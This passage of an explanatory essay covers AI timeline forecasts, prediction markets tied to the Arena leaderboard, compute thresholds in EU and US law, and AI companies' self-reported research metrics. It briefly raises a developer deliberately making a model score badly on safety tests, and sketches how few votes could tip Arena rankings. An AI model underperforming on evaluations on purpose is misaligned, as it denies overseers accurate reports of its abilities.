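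FRI misreported one of the panel's early answers. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that reality most resembled each one. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid, would also answer 23%. After readers pointed this out in comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected the post and the report. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the superforecasting company Good Judgment made the milder complaint that FRI's blog post on a later round had called superforecasters bullish about AI's forecasting ability when the full report was more nuanced.

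FRI's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost at most five times as much as human labour. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

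The 2050 date is conditional. Because the condition has an 80% probability, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date falls in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

The panel also forecast METR's measurements. When the round began, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

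A simple extrapolation would have given a higher forecast. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR had found for recent models' 50% horizon, then over the 255 days from 20 April to 31 December it would go from 1.5 hours to

1.5 × 2^(255/131) ≈ 5.8 hours.

METR's longer-run doubling time of 196 days gives 3.7 hours, close to what the experts said. Perhaps they relied on the older trend, or expected progress to slow.

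### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

Before LEAP, FRI had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, made predictions on 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. In a tournament, a scoring rule determines who did well. A common one charges a forecaster (1 − p)² if an event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability the forecaster gave. Someone whose real belief is q then expects a penalty of

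q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q, so honesty is the best policy.

Forecasts about dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so FRI rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but also to agree with the crowd. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

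By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the short-term questions were known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the predictions with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI achievements, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
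| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the scoring rule above gives the superforecasters a penalty of 0.977² = 0.95 and the experts a penalty of 0.914² = 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have received 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities in each column suggests that the experts' view of AI predicted these results about 65 times as well as the superforecasters' view did. That would be very strong evidence if the four questions were independent, but they all depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four.

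Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in other technologies, where this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Expecting rapid progress made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen, so it may not be a general skill.

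Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so FRI couldn't use track records to judge whose estimates of extinction risk deserved more trust.

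A later exercise produced better predictions of test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people whom the website AI Digest had recruited through social media and its newsletter. They predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 88%, and the result was 80.9%. But they underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

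Half of this group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' respondents, given the same definition, had said 2047. The group predicted test scores well, but that doesn't show that 2030 is right, because those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch also points out that people can agree on next year's scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean.

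### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market, a typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose it costs 60 cents. Somebody who thinks the probability is 70% expects to gain

0.70 × $1 − $0.60 = $0.10

on each contract and has a reason to buy. Somebody who thinks it is 50% has a reason to sell. Their trades push the price up or down until buyers and sellers balance, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability.

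A market price is most reliable as a probability when the event is near and many people trade. If savings earn 4% a year and money in the market earns nothing, $1 in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰ = 68 cents today. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens in ten years could therefore trade at 68 cents even if everyone were certain it would pay. Sarma and colleagues warn that markets with few traders are easy to manipulate. They add that people with a stake in AI companies may accept a loss on a bet if moving the price helps spread a story about how soon AGI will arrive.

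Metaculus, the most widely quoted source of dates for AGI, collects probabilities from users who don't stake money, so it isn't a market in this sense. It scores the forecasts as a tournament would and publishes a combined forecast. It has a good record on questions that have already closed, most of which were short-term.

### Deciding what counts as general AI

A forecast that will be scored needs rules for deciding what happened. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system to pass four tests. It must do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, and on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. It must also learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from less than 100 hours of play, and pass the kind of Turing test (convincing judges in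 conversation that it is human) required to win the silver Loebner Prize.

Two of these conditions have become very hard to check. One relies on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. In March 2025, Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), and recorded the result as "Ambiguous". The question on weakly general AI also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely disclose that data, and if it covers much of the internet, it probably includes more than ten.

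A second Metaculus question, on the first "general" AI system, sets a higher standard. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy on the play-money betting site Manifold, gives the details. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a model car from instructions, and reach 75% in every subject of MMLU. Gema's team found faults in 57 of the MMLU virology questions it checked. To reach 75% on the questions checked, a perfectly informed model would need to match the official answer on 32 of the faulty ones. A model that had memorised the official answers, including the wrong ones, might score higher.

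A public demonstration can settle the question. A credible statement by the system's developers can also settle it, which gives a company some power over the outcome. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it, which returns the decision to expert opinion.

In 2020 Metaculus users expected general AI around 2070. Their median forecast was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 that October, and back to November 2030 in the second half of 2026. The date for weakly general AI moved from October 2027 to June 2028 and then to September 2027. Some of these changes probably reflect new models. Others may come from new participants or from changing views of how moderators will interpret the rules. Some users may also be predicting their own idea of AGI without consulting the rules.

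The latest dates from each method are far apart, partly because each refers to a different event:

| Who answered | When | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
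| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | One system meets the criteria for general AI | November 2030 |

The gap between LEAP and Metaculus is the hardest to explain by definitions alone. LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every office job but doesn't need to build anything physical, whereas the Metaculus system has to assemble a model car. The two groups probably also hold different views, as people who choose to forecast AI on a website may expect faster progress than the experts FRI recruited.

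### Betting on a leaderboard

The betting site Polymarket uses an existing ranking, Arena's text leaderboard, to define the best AI model in its market *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* The winner will be the company whose model ranks highest at noon, New York time, on 31 December. If two companies are still tied on the unrounded score, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins.

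The contract specifies the ranking with style control off, so long and heavily formatted answers keep whatever advantage they have with voters. A similar contract for the end of 2025, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*, used the style-controlled ranking, which was then Arena's default. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick was second under one setting and fifth under the other, so two contracts on the top AI model could resolve to different winners on the same day. Another contract, Polymarket's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?*, depends on an absolute score. But only the differences between Arena's ratings are meaningful, so a model could reach 1550 just because Arena added the same number of points to every rating.

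These contracts extend Arena's authority to people who have never studied its method. Anyone who reads that a company has a 70% chance of having "the best AI model" is reading a forecast of Arena's ranking, usually without being told. Traders also have to follow that ranking over better evidence, because a trader who bet on the model that was superior at real work would lose money if Arena's voters preferred another one.

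They also create a motive to influence the result, as contracts based on LIBOR did for banks. A short calculation shows how few votes might be enough. When a model wins about half its comparisons, a small change Δp in its share of wins changes its rating by about

ΔR = 174 × Δp / (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 695 × Δp.

In early September 2026 the top two models on Arena were two points apart, equivalent to 0.3 percentage points in the share of wins. For a model with 20,000 votes, about 115 extra wins would be enough to close that gap. A cheat would have to recognise the model from its anonymous answers. If the model appeared in one comparison out of twenty, collecting those wins would take some 2,300 comparisons, which would be tedious for one person but easy for a program. Arena might also notice the extra wins and discard them.

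The incentive to manipulate Arena votes for profit depends on how much money a bettor could win. One record of the contract for the end of 2026 listed 89 traders and about $10,000 in trades, too little to justify much effort. But such a small market is also easy to move, so its price is not very informative. Inside information may be a bigger problem than vote manipulation. Employees of AI companies can know when their employer will release a model and how it scored in private tests on Arena, and they could bet on that knowledge.

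### Whether mistakes cost them an audience

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI could prove theorems worth publishing in leading mathematics journals within about 22 years, and solve famous open problems within 27. By the summer of 2026, less than three years later, AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. An early result doesn't by itself refute such a forecast, which leaves some probability for earlier years. But the miss is in the same direction as the tournament's, and a policymaker who had planned around either forecast would have been badly unprepared.

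None of this seems to have driven readers away. RAND was still quoting the 2023 survey in 2026. FRI gave superforecasters a prominent place in its new panel even though they had been worse than experts at predicting AI in the tournament. The number of forecasters on Metaculus's question about general AI rose from 1,499 in early 2025 to about 1,900 in the second half of 2026, by which time the median forecast date had moved back by three years and then returned most of the way.

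People still use these forecasts partly because they have nothing better. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that every group had shortened its estimates and that none was especially reliable. When OpenAI decided that SWE-bench Verified was broken, it could recommend another test. But someone who rejects the surveys, the tournament and Metaculus still has to plan for some date, and an unaided guess is unlikely to be better.

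Long-range forecasts are also hard to prove wrong in time to matter. A forecaster who predicts 2050 can move to 2040 next year, and people will quote the new date as an update without treating the old one as an error. The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

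## Training compute as a measure and a legal threshold

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Unlike a forecast about 2050, which can go unrefuted for decades, the compute used to train an existing model is a fact about the past. It does not measure what the model can do, yet lawmakers in Europe and the United States use it to decide which models need special oversight. No other measure of AI progress has comparable legal force.

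### Two ways to count operations

For each token of training text, a model uses every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each of them. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for anyone to do the sum. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

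6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

In many newer models only some of the parameters work on any one token, and N then counts only those active ones.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 AI chips. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision Meta used, and Meta's utilisation was about 40%. Multiplying time, speed and utilisation gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% more than the first method.

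Both methods need figures that most leading companies keep secret. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and companies rarely reveal how much text their models generated in training.

### Epoch's records of models and data centres

Epoch AI's database of AI models covers more than 3,000 systems, the earliest from 1950. If a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, Epoch applies the formula. Otherwise it estimates the compute from reports about the hardware or from test scores. It labels each estimate by how far off it may be, and even a "confident" estimate may be off by about a factor of three. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore describe a model trained with 7 × 10^25, so it is a poor guide to whether the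 model crossed a legal threshold of 10^26.

Data centres are harder to hide. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a cost of $6.4 billion. The estimates are based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips.

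Epoch AI estimated in a 6 November 2026 comparison that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. That implies nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Horinger's current capacity would have matched the world record in August 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since.

A data centre's capacity sets an upper limit on the training that can happen there. If all of Horinger's chips worked on one model at the speed and utilisation of Meta's H100s, they would perform 10^26 operations in

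10^26 / (81,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or 36 days. Colossus 2 would need about two and a half days. The gap between the sites affects how many large models and experiments their owners can run. It doesn't keep the smaller site below any threshold now in law.

### How compute gained authority

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Later records show slower but still rapid growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from Epoch, reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, doubling about every six months.

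OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan then gave people a reason to care about the number. In 2020 they reported that a language model's pretraining loss L falls predictably as its training compute C grows, provided the developer divides that compute well between parameters and text:

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. This pattern was regular enough that a company could train small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger one would perform before paying for it. Executives used such curves to justify spending on chips. Officials could also conclude that the most capable, and possibly the most dangerous, models would be those trained with the most compute.

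### The thresholds and what they trigger

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the first important threshold, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but state law still uses the same figure. The EU had meanwhile chosen a threshold a tenth of that size.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing the threshold triggers |
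|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Duties in force since August 2025, and fines possible since August 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
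| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | A transparency report for each new model and incident reports, with further duties for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports from large developers |

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers also have to publish a safety framework and assess the risks of using their models internally. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Illinois has also passed a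 frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer planning a training run knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, so it can tell in advance whether a compute threshold will apply. It can't get test scores until it has a model to test. A developer could also deliberately make its model score badly, or dispute whether the test measures danger, but it would find little to dispute in a count of operations. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

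California's legislature wrote these considerations into SB 53. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* shows that the state, when reviewing its definitions, must aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. In Porter's terms, this is a rule of calculation for officials who expect powerful companies to challenge their judgement.

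In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that also used the 10^26 threshold, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A California Assembly analysis quotes his complaint that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold but imposed much lighter duties.

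### Why the same compute buys more ability each year

The scaling laws describe what compute achieves with a given method, and methods improve. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula this took 5.9 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than the 5.0 × 10^23 for the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher.

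Researchers express such progress as a factor g by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability shrinks each year. After t years, a model that once needed C₀ operations needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

A 2024 study by Epoch researchers found that this requirement halved about every eight months, which makes g about 3. Ho and colleagues, comparing models on the capability scale behind the ECI, later estimated g at about 6 and considered this broadly consistent with earlier work. The difference matters for a fixed threshold. Between October 2023 and October 2026, the compute needed for an ability that had required 10^26 operations would have fallen to 10^26/27, or 3.7 × 10^24, at the slower rate and to 4.6 × 10^23 at the faster rate.

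These calculations assume that every developer benefits equally, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses techniques that help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If many techniques behave like this, an efficiency factor measured at the largest companies overstates how quickly small developers can catch up.

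Later training further weakens the link between compute and capability. DeepSeek's V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company then turned V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning, which it said cost $294,000, about 5% of the reported cost of V3. R1, released in January 2025, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. R1 therefore matched a leading American model on this competition while remaining well below even the European threshold.

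### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is too crude to determine how dangerous a model is, but good enough to select the models that regulators should examine more closely. It is acceptable for a first filter to catch many harmless models, because regulators can clear them after a closer look. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody then examines it closely.

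The EU's rule resembles such a filter. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line on other grounds, including its benchmark scores. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. California's SB 53 has no other route to designation, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model under the law, whatever it can do. The filter argument therefore supports the European rule much better than the Californian one, unless very few capable models fall below California's threshold of 10^26.

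### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also predicted that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

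The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had left that later stage out of its count. But Anthropic didn't say which models were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, noted that "most" would still allow Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above it.

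Nesov's own estimates show how outsiders could err. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and 120 training tokens for each parameter. The formula then gives

6 × N × 120N = 720 × (6.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 3.0 × 10^26.

After the disclosure he lowered his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each:

6 × N × 60N = 360 × (4.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

Neither pair of guesses is absurd, but only the first puts the models above California's threshold. Someone with the developer's records may find compute hard to dispute, but everyone else has been relying on estimates like these. Kaplan's statement is a company's report about its own models, and Anthropic gave no figures for individual models that would let anyone test it.

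Compute is still important to AI companies. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a training run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation costs about $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 70 times as much. Much of that money goes to serving customers. Some also goes to experiments, which is why Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours limits on research compute instead.

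### What follows for a line at 10^26 and one at 10^25

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because a developer qualifies by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above that threshold, so California can't require one for a leading Claude model trained with less compute. A competitor that never exceeded the threshold in any training run would not be covered by the law, however capable its models were.

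How officials count can also decide the outcome. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7.3 × 10^25 operations, partly on 10 trillion tokens written by a larger model with two trillion active parameters. Writing that text takes

2 × (2 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^25

operations. With this included, the total is 1.13 × 10^26. The European Commission's guidelines count compute spent on generating training data. SB 53 mentions the original training run and later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but says nothing about text written by another model. A developer near the line would have a reason to shift work from one category to the other, which is how Goodhart's law would be likely to affect this measure.

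The disclosure poses much less of a problem for the European threshold of 10^25. Kaplan said that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but they could still have used well over 10^25, and Nesov's revised guess is about seven times that threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of three to six a year, however, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10^25 within 13 to 22 months. The leading companies will probably use the efficiency gains to build better models, and so stay above the threshold, but others could match today's frontier models while staying below it.

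The lower threshold also covers more developers. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, 机器之心 reports, and in October its draft federal bill with that threshold was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 associated with leading models.

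Four days after Sacks's remarks of 30 November, Kaplan's disclosure showed that a threshold of 10^27 operations was far too high to cover most Claude models, including some at the frontier. Sacks's worry about small companies is more reasonable, since a run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $14 million at the price assumed above. California's revenue test offers a way to address that worry, because legislators could lower the compute threshold and still reserve the expensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

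### Why the law has not followed the science

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California lawmakers provided for regular reviews of SB 53's definition of a frontier model because cheaper computing might push too many models over its compute threshold. Efficiency gains have instead let some of the most capable models stay under it.

An early version of the bill would have let California's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the California Department of Technology now only recommends changes to the law's definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it stopped taking public comments on the definitions on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. Even if the department recommends a new threshold, the old one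 will apply until legislators amend the law. New York would have to change its own law separately, much as each contract that named LIBOR needed its own substitute.

The executive order's threshold disappeared much faster, and for political reasons. One president had created it and another could revoke it with a signature, at a time when scientists thought more highly of compute as a measure than they do now. How long a threshold lasts depends more on who can change it than on how well it tracks ability.

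California may make the compute threshold less important without replacing it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the governor's office, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Legislators who want to keep a single threshold will struggle to find a better indicator that meets their own criteria. A capability index tracks ability more closely than compute does, but a developer can't know its model's score before training, and afterward would have to decide whether to trust whoever calculated the score.

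## What AI companies report about themselves and how outsiders check it

AI companies publish figures about their own research that nobody else can calculate, such as how much of the work AI agents do and how much they speed it up. A company may have reasons to inflate or understate these figures. People can also be sincerely wrong about how much AI helps them, as METR found in a controlled trial in early 2025.

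### Sixteen developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, developers might have used AI only on the tasks that suited it best, which would have made the tools look more helpful than they were.

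The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to an update on this research (METR, 2026). The trial was small, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even if AI slowed the developers by only 2%, their estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points. They made this error although they had nothing to gain from exaggerating.

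METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these estimates understate the savings, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

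A small amount of withholding can hide a large effect. Suppose developers held back a fifth of their work, on which AI would have halved the time, and AI saved 4% on the rest. The true saving would be

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 13%,

about three times what the trial would show. An outside analysis of METR's data found a pattern that fits. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain. The tasks they withheld were probably ones where they expected even more.

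The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. By February 2026 METR had concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, though its trial could no longer measure by how much. The finding about self-assessment has held up better. When Anthropic published a survey in which the median heavy user of its models reported doubled output, the LessWrong user wunan cited the trial as a reason not to believe those reports.

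METR still uses surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that no experiment could. In a 2026 survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The two can differ a great deal if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

Companies can keep records of what their agents do, which are better evidence than their employees' impressions. In *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure compares agents' running time with people's working time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure shows how much work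 OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Task completion rates are more informative. OpenAI has an AI agent examine researchers' sessions with coding agents and classify each task as a success or a failure when it can determine the outcome. It groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. In a November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users.

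Every model in METR's time-horizon tests attempts the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change from month to month. Suppose agents did only the two kinds of work just mentioned, and monitoring made up 39% of it. The overall success rate would be

0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%.

If researchers noticed that agents were good at monitoring and raised monitoring's share to half, the rate would rise to 52% even if the agents had not improved. The rate can also understate progress. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more demanding work than before, which would hold the rate down while the agents improved.

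OpenAI's September charts also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 37 of 100 tasks succeed, 43 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 37/80, or 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. A constant share of unclear cases would not produce a doubling between March and October, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is harder to trust because outsiders can't read the sessions and reclassify them.

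OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses of these figures. It reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. It also warned that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power. Others tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat the numbers. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, makes an automated estimate sound like the score on a marked exam.

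The September post also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction the system may need. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result, so the announcement adds little evidence beyond the completion rates.

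### Anthropic's three measures

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of measures that other developers could publish too. They cover how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents working on the company's systems, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported the proposal to technology readers the same day. The best-known result, that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, appears in a Korean programming forum's summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

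Any such share depends on how the company divides research into tasks and how it weights them. If Claude leads four tasks in a project that would each take a person an hour, and people lead six tasks of five hours each, Claude leads 40% of the tasks but only 4/34, or 12%, of the work measured in human hours. An outsider would need the underlying records to choose between these figures or to see whether a company had changed its method between reports.

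A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued that the share of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude runs hundreds of small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, its share goes up even if the important decisions take as long as ever. Forecasters have extended the trend anyway, and Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027.

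Counts of code raise a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this implies for research. In a standard economic model, output is proportional to

code^s × (other work)^(1−s),

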